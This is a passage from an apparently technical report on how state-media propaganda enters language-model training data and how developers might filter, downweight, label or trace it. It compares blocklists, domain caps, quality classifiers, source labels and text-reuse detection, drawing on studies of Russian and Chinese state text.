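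They also dropped sources with more than four subdomains, which are typically spam. Most of the Pravda network consists of dozens of subdomains of one domain, so a rule like this might catch such a network before anyone exposes it. It would also drop blog hosts that give every writer a subdomain.

Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained after filtering with the lists. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics by vocabulary and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the documents. Deleting topics can remove state-produced text on unlisted sites, but it presumably also removes what exiled Russian journalists write about the war. The team did not measure how any of this filtering changed the model's political answers, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian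 propaganda.

A list would be even less effective against Chinese state text. Known government and news websites supply only 12.2% of the matching documents in CulturaX, so blocking them all would remove one Chinese document in thirteen but lower the share of documents that match only from 1.64% to about 1.56%. About a quarter of the documents lack reliable addresses, so a developer could not check them against a list.

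Blocklists also lag behind new networks. CheckFirst's count of Pravda articles begins in June 2023, eight months before VIGINUM exposed the network. Developers can apply the current list to old snapshots when they train a new model, so the delay mainly affects models trained before a network is listed.

### Caps and mixture weights

A domain cap limits how many documents each domain can contribute. It requires no judgement about the publisher, and it would affect a lot of text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that domains with more than about 1,000 documents each make up 0.2% of the domains in DCLM-Baseline but supply 41.6% of the data.

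A cap of 1,000 pages per source would keep one in forty of the roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl's archive if they counted as one source, but it would keep them all if the operators spread them evenly over forty domains. It would not affect a ministry's article that ninety newspapers each print once. It would also cut Wikipedia to 1,000 articles unless the developer made an exception, and the developer would then again have to decide which publishers deserve one.

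Mixture weights are more flexible. The developer divides the data into groups and decides how heavily training draws on each. If group *g* holds a share *p*_*g* of the text and has weight *w*_*g*, its share of training is

*w*_*g* × *p*_*g* / Σ (*w*_*h* × *p*_*h*)

where the sum runs over all groups *h*. Suppose state-controlled outlets supply 5% of the text in some language. With a weight of 0.2, and 1 for everything else, they would supply about 1% of the training text. The model would still learn their vocabulary and the facts they report, but with far fewer exposures.

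However, the published recipes do not group pages by publisher. Olmo 3's recipe groups them by topic and quality tier, and *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts them by topic and format. Under either scheme, a Pravda article and an independent report about the same battle could easily share a group. A developer would again need a list of publishers to weight the two differently.

### Quality classifiers as a preference for some sources

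A quality classifier usually scores a document's text without using its URL, but it can still favour publishers whose style resembles its training examples. GPT-3's filter selected text similar to mainstream news and Wikipedia. According to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), it favoured writers from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds.

Newer classifiers may instead give news low scores. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:" were among the words that most raised a page's score in the classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier of this type gave many well-written, informative texts a score of zero, possibly because the examples of good text it was trained on were mostly questions and answers, with few news articles. A Xinhua report could therefore score high on one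 classifier and low on another, and an independent newspaper's report would probably score similarly on each.

Publishers can also change their writing style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested a classifier on web pages rewritten to sound like Wikipedia, and its average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Anyone with access to a language model can rewrite propaganda in the same style.

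Filtering for quality also does not seem to change the politics of a dataset much. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared four English pretraining datasets that different teams had filtered differently. The datasets' stances on eight policy issues had an average correlation of 0.96, although some positions, including those on foreign policy, were stronger in some datasets than in others. The study did not examine state media separately, so it is only indirect evidence about how filtering affects state media content.

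### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl cannot archive the whole web, so its software sets how many pages to take from each site. The November 2026 snapshot averages about 53 pages per host. A site with thousands of pages in the archive therefore has much more weight than average before any filtering starts, and model developers who rely on the archive do not control this allocation. A site's page count can also rise quickly, as it did for the Pravda network.

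Publishers influence the result too, because many now tell crawlers to stay away. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows how this changed the mix of state media in FineWeb's English data. It uses ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that covers both government mouthpieces and editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages. Multiplying these figures gives a clearer picture:

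| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent public outlets | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets grew only slightly as a share of the data, while independent ones almost disappeared. The sharpest change came in 2024, probably because independent outlets opted out of crawling far more often than controlled ones. Developers could therefore shift the balance at least as much by getting permission to use independent reporting as by blocking state media.

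Repeated crawling adds further weight. FineWeb and FineWeb-2 together contain 118 million state-media articles, but only 58 million would remain after deduplication across the whole collection.

### Training with source labels

With the tools described so far, a developer or a crawler determines how much weight a source gets. Source labels leave that to the model. The developer puts the web address in front of each document, so the model learns to predict the text given the address. Ordinary pretraining omits the address, and *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models can then distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style.

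Gao and colleagues tested source labels by training models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The labels raised the average score on ten standard tasks from 55.7 to 56.7. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third.

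The labels also made it possible to steer the model through its prompt. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. It had evidently learned that text from these sites differs. But replacing every address with a random string during training produced the same average score, 56.7, as the real addresses did, which suggests that the main benefit comes from showing which documents belong together.

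None of this shows that the model discounts false claims from bad sources. TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, is the closest of the ten tasks to a test of that. Labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training on 240 billion tokens without labels raised it to 37.8.

Allen-Zhu and Li studied a simpler case in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using artificial biographies as the useful text. When seven eighths of the training data was junk, models stored far fewer of the useful facts. Adding one special token to the start of each useful document, as a stand-in for a domain name, reversed much of this loss. A model trained this way with 300 exposures to each useful fact stored about as much as one trained with 100 exposures and no junk.

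Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that whether a text counted as "useful" here depended on how often the data covered its subject, not on whether the text agreed with other sources. By that standard, a propaganda network that keeps repeating its stories might look like a useful source.

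#### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether reliability affects how much a model uses a statement. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements about who each alias was. One random tag marked statements that matched the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, all true and without any questions and answers. The model made more use of the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it held up over 20 runs and was stronger in larger models.

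Two further results are less encouraging. When the "reliable" tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the other data. A model could therefore learn to rely on a state broadcaster that is accurate about sport and the weather, and then absorb its false claims about a war. In one test, the model also absorbed statements better when they had a tag it had never seen than when they had the reliable tag. The researchers cannot explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on everything in one stage. Still, a model might not discount a new domain just because it is unfamiliar.

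Models' existing preferences for certain sources could also work in a state's favour. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory texts from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, though repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. The texts were in the prompt, not the training data, but a model that learned similar preferences from source labels might give extra weight to a ministry's website.

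#### Labels on real news

In the newest experiment, *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English news, with or without the address, country and continent in front of each article. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, naming first one country and then another in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with these labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

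Labelling documents with just their web address provided most of the benefit in modelling regional text. But labels could not make up for leaving a whole continent out of the training data, so they would not replace independent reporting that a government had suppressed or a publisher had withheld from crawlers.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores, like URLs, speed up training when used as labels. However, in experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at identifying the type of text from a short passage. This could matter in practice because users rarely say what kind of source they want an answer from.

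None of these experiments tested contested political claims. Some of the questions from Mukherjee and colleagues concern politics and government, but the correct answers to those questions differ between countries. It is still unknown whether labels would make a model less likely to treat a false story from a state outlet as true.

### Three ways to publish state text

| Tool | An openly state-owned outlet | A network of new domains | State text on ordinary sites |
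|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Removes it | Removes it after somebody exposes the network | Misses it |
| Domain cap | Shrinks a large archive | Works if the sites count as one source | Has almost no effect |
| Low mixture weight | Reduces it as far as the developer chooses | Does the same after exposure | Misses it |
| Quality classifier | Depends on the style | Depends on the style | Depends on the style and the rest of the page |
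| Fewer pages from the crawler | Shrinks a large archive | Works if the limit covers the whole network | Has almost no effect |
| Source labels | Let the model learn the outlet's record, for better or worse | Give it little to learn from at first | Attach the host's reputation to the state's text |

Deduplication makes the problem in the last column worse, because the one copy it keeps of a state agency's article may well come from a newspaper's website. Blocking the agency's site first doesn't help, because deduplication will still keep one of the newspapers' copies.

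A developer could instead treat a whole duplicate cluster as state text if any page in it comes from a listed site. That would catch every copy, but also every independent agency report that a state outlet had reprinted. Pravda copied the phone call story from Radio Prima, a Belgian station, so this rule would label the station's own item as Pravda's.

### Text the site's owner did not write

Reader comments pose a similar problem, because a comment under a respected newspaper's article carries the newspaper's address. Graf and colleagues suggest several remedies but do not test them. They recommend that extraction software separate comments from the article, and it could then drop the comments or filter them by quality or age. Developers could also use *provenance*, information about where a text came from and how it got onto the page, to flag or downweight pages that let anyone post without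 an account. They could compare captures of the same page over time to find newly added comments.

Separating the comments is the most precise of these measures because it doesn't change the article's weight. Downweighting whole pages would lower an article's weight just because it has a comment form under it. This would probably hurt many small publishers, because the blogging software WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. Comparing captures requires an earlier capture, and about 35% of the pages in the November 2026 snapshot came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited. None of these measures would affect an article that a newspaper's editors chose to take from a government.

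### Who decides which sources count

State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled in 2025. As a result, 58.3% of the American state-media pages in FineWeb's English data count as controlled, while none would have under the previous year's labels. A developer who blocked controlled outlets would have kept a 2015 Voice of America article under the old labels and deleted the same article under the new ones. Using each outlet's rating from the year an article was published would avoid this, but developers would still depend on someone's ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which compares models' trust in eight news outlets with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, warns that these ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

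Bergmanis and colleagues answer that they blocked sanctioned domains to comply with EU law. That is reason enough for a company in Latvia, but a developer elsewhere could cite its own government's list of forbidden outlets with equal justification. Their argument for the topic filter is better. Russians who publicly oppose the war face up to 15 years in prison, so the law makes Russian web text on the subject more one-sided than what people would freely write. A developer can check for such laws in any country, including its own, without judging each article.

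Sources also get weighted when a developer makes no list of weights, because the crawler, publishers' opt-outs and the quality classifier all affect how much text from each source ends up in the training data. Mostly, nobody has chosen the resulting weights, whereas outsiders can at least read and dispute a published list.

### What a blocked source takes with it

In some languages, state and public media supply a large part of all web text. The figures below combine their share of FineWeb-2 with the proportion that comes from controlled outlets, to show what a developer would lose by blocking those outlets:

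| Language | Pages from state and public media | Pages lost by blocking controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |

Losing a tenth of the Uyghur pages would hurt training but not make it impossible. The loss in quality could be greater than the loss in volume, because much of the other web text in small languages is poor. Giving these pages a low weight would preserve more of the language than blocking them. Developers can also give more weight to other publishers. All the outlets from Belarus in the dataset are controlled, so the Belarusian pages from uncontrolled outlets must come from broadcasters abroad. Tilde repeated its data for small languages up to 2.5 times, which makes up for lost volume but not lost variety.

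Blocking propaganda may also leave a model less able to recognize it. A model that was never trained on the Kremlin's story about American biological laboratories may fail to recognize the story when a user mentions it, or may repeat it as fact after fetching a page that contains it. The model would still learn about well-known falsehoods from news reports and fact-checks, which describe the claims they refute, but these help much less with a story as obscure as the phone call. Labels would keep the state's version in the data along with its origin, which seems better than deleting it if models do learn to use the labels that way.

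Another option is to give the model the other side's text as well. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested this for retrieval, with questions about disputed territories. Models answered more consistently across languages when they could draw on state media from all the claimant countries than when they could draw only on state media from the country whose language the question was in. However, their English answers agreed less with Wikipedia, which the study used as its standard for accuracy.

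## Tracing text reuse to find copies that deduplication misses

Source weighting misses government text that appears on ordinary websites. Researchers who study newspapers, plagiarism and propaganda find such text by comparing it with a suspected original, a method called tracing text reuse.

Tracing doesn't delete anything, so it can count a single shared paragraph as a match. It also records which documents match, so a researcher can investigate which was published first. A developer who wants to do both should trace before deduplicating, because deduplication discards most of the copies, usually along with their URLs and dates.

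### How researchers find reused text

The simplest method cuts documents into short overlapping sequences, as fuzzy deduplication does. *Studying the History of the Arabic Language* (2018) gives typical lengths of about four words or sixteen characters. Software stores a hash of each sequence in an index so it can quickly find other documents that contain the same sequence.

When texts are compared by their five-word sequences, the cosine cut-off of 0.2 that Waight and colleagues used can find a complete story on a page up to 25 times as long, whereas a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 can find it only on a page up to 1.25 times as long.

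**Local alignment** can detect copied text even when edits break up the shared word sequences. For example, "the situation at the front is catastrophic" and "the situation on the front is now catastrophic" have no five-word sequence in common, but an alignment program can still match six of the seven words in the first version by allowing one replacement and one addition. The program adds points for matches, subtracts points for differences, and selects the stretch of each text that gives the highest total.

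Aligning every pair of documents in full would take far too long, so programs first find short matches, called seeds, and then try to extend them. Passim, a free program often used on historical newspapers, finds candidate pairs by their shared word sequences before aligning them. The Viral Texts project, which studies reprinting in nineteenth-century American newspapers, has identified over 100,000 groups of reprinted passages, according to *Viral Images* (2026). Even with seeds, alignment took 3.5 months on a computing cluster for *STEREO* (2021), a study of 4.2 million scientific publications.

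A single short match may be only a proverb or a famous quotation. *Pair-Level Essay-Scale Republication and Reuse from Fragmented Historical Text Reuse* (2026) therefore combines all the matches between two documents to determine whether one is a republication of the other. One of its measures is the share of the source text that the matches cover.

Neural matching handles scanning errors and heavy cuts better. Silcock and colleagues added a second model that processes two articles together, and used it only on pairs that their first model rated as similar. This raised the score for grouping reprints from 91.5 to 93.7, compared with 75.0 for counting shared word sequences. The first model grouped 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, but it processes at most the first 512 tokens of an article, so it would miss a story further down a long web page.

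*American Stories* (2023) also found that neural matching worked best, in a test on newspaper front pages from a single day in 1916. Hashing came second and the Viral Texts method third, although the Viral Texts method was designed for whole pages, not separate articles.

### Searching a training corpus

Anyone who has a suspicious text can look for it in public training data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built search and counting tools and applied them to ten corpora. A user can enter a phrase and see which documents contain it and how many times it appears. The counting tools can process more than 35 terabytes on one server with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory.

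Infini-gram, another search tool, uses suffix arrays to find exact word sequences. OLMoTrace builds on it to link parts of a model's answer to identical passages in the training data. Such a link shows that the wording was in the data, but not that any particular document caused the answer.

Exact searches can miss passages with small edits. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) looks for chains of matches instead. The software hashes each document's word sequences and keeps the smallest hash in each sliding window as a fingerprint, along with its position. If a passage starts at character 200 of the suspicious text and character 5,200 of a web page, each matching fingerprint will appear about 5,000 characters later in the web page than in the text. Chance matches have no such consistent offset. Adding a 20-character phrase changes the offset of later fingerprints only slightly,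 so the software can still join them into one chain.

In a test on 171 million web pages, this method separated edited copies from reshuffled or paraphrased texts with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.691 for MinHash. Indexing the pages took around 570 processor-hours, or under two hours on a cluster. However, the copies were artificial and each shared about half a page with its original, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find a planted comment of 37 words.

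### How researchers identified 530,694 scripted articles

To trace state media, a researcher needs texts that the state is known to have written. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identified such texts in Chinese newspapers in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. They use the term *scripted propaganda* for articles that the government writes and makes newspapers reprint with light changes.

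*Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, describes how researchers identified scripted articles in 46 Party and commercial newspapers. They grouped similar articles published on the same day and treated a group as scripted if it included at least 10 of the newspapers. Ordinary syndicated material, such as weather reports and football news, rarely appears in so many of these papers at once. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

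In a collection of about 10 million articles from 2012 to 2022, they classified 530,694 as scripted. These classifications are predictions from the pattern, because leaked orders aren't available for every article. The scripts also cover subjects that a filter for political language might miss, such as a factual-sounding report from May 2012 about heavy rain and the disaster response.

This collection also shows how many copies ordinary deduplication can miss. If every scripted article belongs to a group of at least ten, the 530,694 articles come from at most about 53,000 scripts. Yet 423,134 articles remained after Waight and colleagues deduplicated and cleaned the collection for their study of language models. By this estimate, at least seven eighths of those are further versions of a script already in the collection, though the deduplication may have been meant to remove only very close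 copies.

#### Choosing the 0.2 cut-off

Waight and colleagues chose the 0.2 cut-off because both of their research assistants saw copying in the great majority of pairs just above it. The team drew the pairs at random from several bands of similarity, some below 0.2, and the assistants looked for overlap beyond fixed expressions that two writers might use independently. The assistants agreed on 88.2% of all pairs. Their agreement score was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

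This supports the cut-off for avoiding false matches, but it doesn't show how many real copies score below 0.2. When the team needed web text without state wording for comparison, they required a similarity below 0.1, leaving the status of text scoring between 0.1 and 0.2 uncertain. The assistants also checked only newspaper scripts, not articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app, although Waight and colleagues expect similar results for the app articles.

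### What timing and ownership add

Shared text shows at most that two documents have a common source. Timing can narrow down the explanation, because an order to print an article reaches every newspaper at once, but a news agency's report does too. Silcock and colleagues note that news agencies and syndicates once supplied over half the content of American local newspapers. A rule that flags any article printed in ten newspapers in one day could therefore have flagged ordinary agency reports there. The rule is more convincing for China because the researchers could compare its results with leaked orders.

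In *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*, Schlessinger, Bennet and colleagues (2025) used the order of publication to study influence between outlets. They collected 618,328 quotations from 123,396 articles in European and Russian media and looked for cases where one outlet used a quotation after another had published it. Their neural matching found 94% of the matching quotations, and 78% of its matches were correct.

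They gave each outlet *i* a score for its possible influence on outlet *j*:

*k*_*ij* = Σ (1 / √*n*_*q*) × √*u*_*jq* × (*a*_*ijq* / *u*_*jq*)

The sum runs over all quotations *q*, where *n*_*q* is the number of outlets that used the quotation, *u*_*jq* is the number of times outlet *j* used it, and *a*_*ijq* is how many of those uses came after outlet *i* first published it. A quotation that *j* uses once, after *i*, adds 0.71 to the score if only those two outlets used it. It adds 0.13 if 57 outlets did, as with an American statement about Turkey's purchase of Russian air-defence systems. Schlessinger and colleagues assume that a quotation used this widely is general knowledge.

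Waight, Yuan and colleagues instead treat wide use of a text as a sign that a central authority ordered it. Both approaches make sense for their purposes, but the formula would discount a government script because so many newspapers had printed it.

Even when the order of publication is correct, it overstates influence, since two reporters may have taken the same quotation from a press conference they both attended. Schlessinger and colleagues therefore estimated what each outlet would have quoted without the other, allowing for shared geography and other similarities. On average, they attributed 24.2% of the cases in which other Russian outlets followed state-controlled media in using a quotation to the state media's influence. This figure depends on how well their model accounts for other reasons to use the same quotation.

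Ownership can provide evidence that text and dates cannot. Twenty websites with the same story about Zelenskyy's phone call might have copied it independently, but VIGINUM's finding that one company was behind the Pravda network makes coordination a much better explanation. Common ownership alone is not enough either, because a newspaper chain can openly print one column in all its papers.

In training data, the order of publication can be hard to establish. Common Crawl records when it captured a page, and its crawler may reach a copy before the original. A developer would need publication dates from the pages themselves, but a dishonest publisher can change those dates.

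### Giving less weight to documents with a common origin

A developer could use reuse links to group documents that draw on the same text, then limit the group's influence. The developer wouldn't need to prove coordination, because eighty versions of one report aren't independent sources even if every editor chose freely to print it.

Suppose 100 documents support a claim and 50 independent documents contradict it. Of the supporting documents, 20 are independent and 80 are newspaper versions of the same government script, edited enough that deduplication keeps them all. The developer could keep only a few of the 80, label them with their common origin, or give each one less weight.

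One possible formula gives each of the *m* documents in a group a weight of *m*^(*a* − 1), so the whole group has a weight of *m*^*a*. Setting *a* to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 makes the group count as one document, and setting it to 0.5 makes the group's weight the square root of its size.

| Treatment | Weight of the 80 scripted documents | Support against contradiction | Share that supports the claim |
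|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication only | 80 | 100 to 50 | 67% |
| Labels, with no change in weight | 80 | 100 to 50 | 67% |
| Square root of the group's size | 8.9 | 28.9 to 50 | 37% |
| Cap of five documents | 5 | 25 to 50 | 33% |
| Whole group counts as one | 1 | 21 to 50 | 30% |

Finding the common origin matters more than choosing among the last three rows, since all three turn a two-to-one majority into a minority. Labels help only if the model learns to give the script less weight.

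A cap of five would also discard 75 documents, including anything their editors had added to the script. The developer could avoid this by reducing the weight of only the shared passages and leaving the newspapers' own paragraphs at full weight.

None of the published recipes for Olmo 3, TxT360, FineWeb2, xGen-small and TildeOpen weights loosely matching documents by common origin. Olmo 3 comes closest by removing repeated passages, but it only catches long, exact repeats within the same shard. Companies that don't publish their methods may do more.

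The effect could be large for the Chinese part of CulturaX. If the developer assigned each of the 3.1 million matching documents to one state article and kept at most one document per article, no more than about 622,000 would remain. Their share of the dataset would fall from 1.64% to about 0.33%, a far bigger drop than a blocklist would achieve. But many of the removed documents would be local pages that merely repeat some official phrases, which is another reason to reduce the weight of passages instead of whole documents.

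Grouping can also go badly wrong if the software joins every document linked by shared text. If page A shares a script with page B, and B shares a football report with page C, all three go into one group. Many of the CulturaX matches are pages that combine unrelated texts, so such chains could merge much of the Chinese political web into one group. Silcock and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting groups joined by only a few links. Assigning each passage to a particular source text would be safer still.

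### Harmless text that tracing would flag

News agency reports are false positives if the developer labels every large group as propaganda, but not if the developer is counting independent sources. Suppose 45 of the 50 contradictions in the example are versions of one agency report. Counting each group as one leaves 21 supporting documents and 6 contradictions, so a large majority again supports the claim. This fairly reflects the number of independent accounts, but it makes a false claim look stronger if only the agency's reporter had checked it.

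Statutes cause a different problem, because court rulings and legal guides quote the same law without relying on one another's arguments. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) dealt with a similar problem in scientific papers by removing reference lists, trying to identify quoted passages, and leaving out papers from very large collaborations, whose long author lists looked like reused text. A developer could likewise exclude the text of known laws before matching.

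Public health notices are harder to handle, because a cap can reduce the influence of correct advice. If the 80 documents carried a health ministry's vaccination notice and the 50 contradictions were separately written rumours, counting the notice once would give the rumours the majority. Such official messages may well affect models, since a small study of vaccination schedules by Waight and colleagues concluded that institutions other than state media can influence them too. A developer can't simply exempt health information from the cap, because SCCEI reports that China's scripted articles on COVID-19 included case counts and treatments.

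Critical reports often quote the text they criticize. A 500-word fact-check that reproduces a little over 100 words of a 500-word script would reach the 0.2 cut-off and join the script's group. The readers who labelled the newspaper data for Silcock and colleagues avoided this by counting two articles as copies only if both came from the same original article, so a shared quotation wasn't enough.

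It is also hard to tell from shared words alone what a writer thinks of them. In the data from Schlessinger and colleagues, the Russian state outlet RT Russian seemed slightly pro-American because it often quoted American officials who criticized Russia. RT usually surrounded those quotations with the Kremlin's replies. Reducing the weight of only the quoted passage would leave a fact-checker's argument at full weight, but it would do the same for RT's commentary.

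### Rewrites and translations that tracing misses

Typical rewrites by language models fall below even the 0.2 cut-off. Local alignment can find a quotation that the model left intact, but not a paragraph it fully reworded. Olsen and colleagues did not design their method for heavy rewriting or translation, and their benchmark counts sufficiently paraphrased text as a non-match.

Influence operations already use this kind of rewriting. *Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. Most of its content came from other outlets, either copied whole or rewritten with AI. Tracing could find the sources of the copied articles but would probably miss those of many rewritten ones, so a low match rate might only mean the site had switched to rewriting.

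Finding translated copies requires comparing meaning. *Quantifying Narrative Similarity Across Languages* presents a way to measure whether articles in different languages tell the same story, and uses it to follow Russian claims about a Ukrainian bioweapons programme onto American news sites. This method might link all eleven language versions of the phone call story. But like other comparisons of meaning, it might also link independent reports of the same event, so a developer who capped the whole group would discard real confirmation along with the copies.
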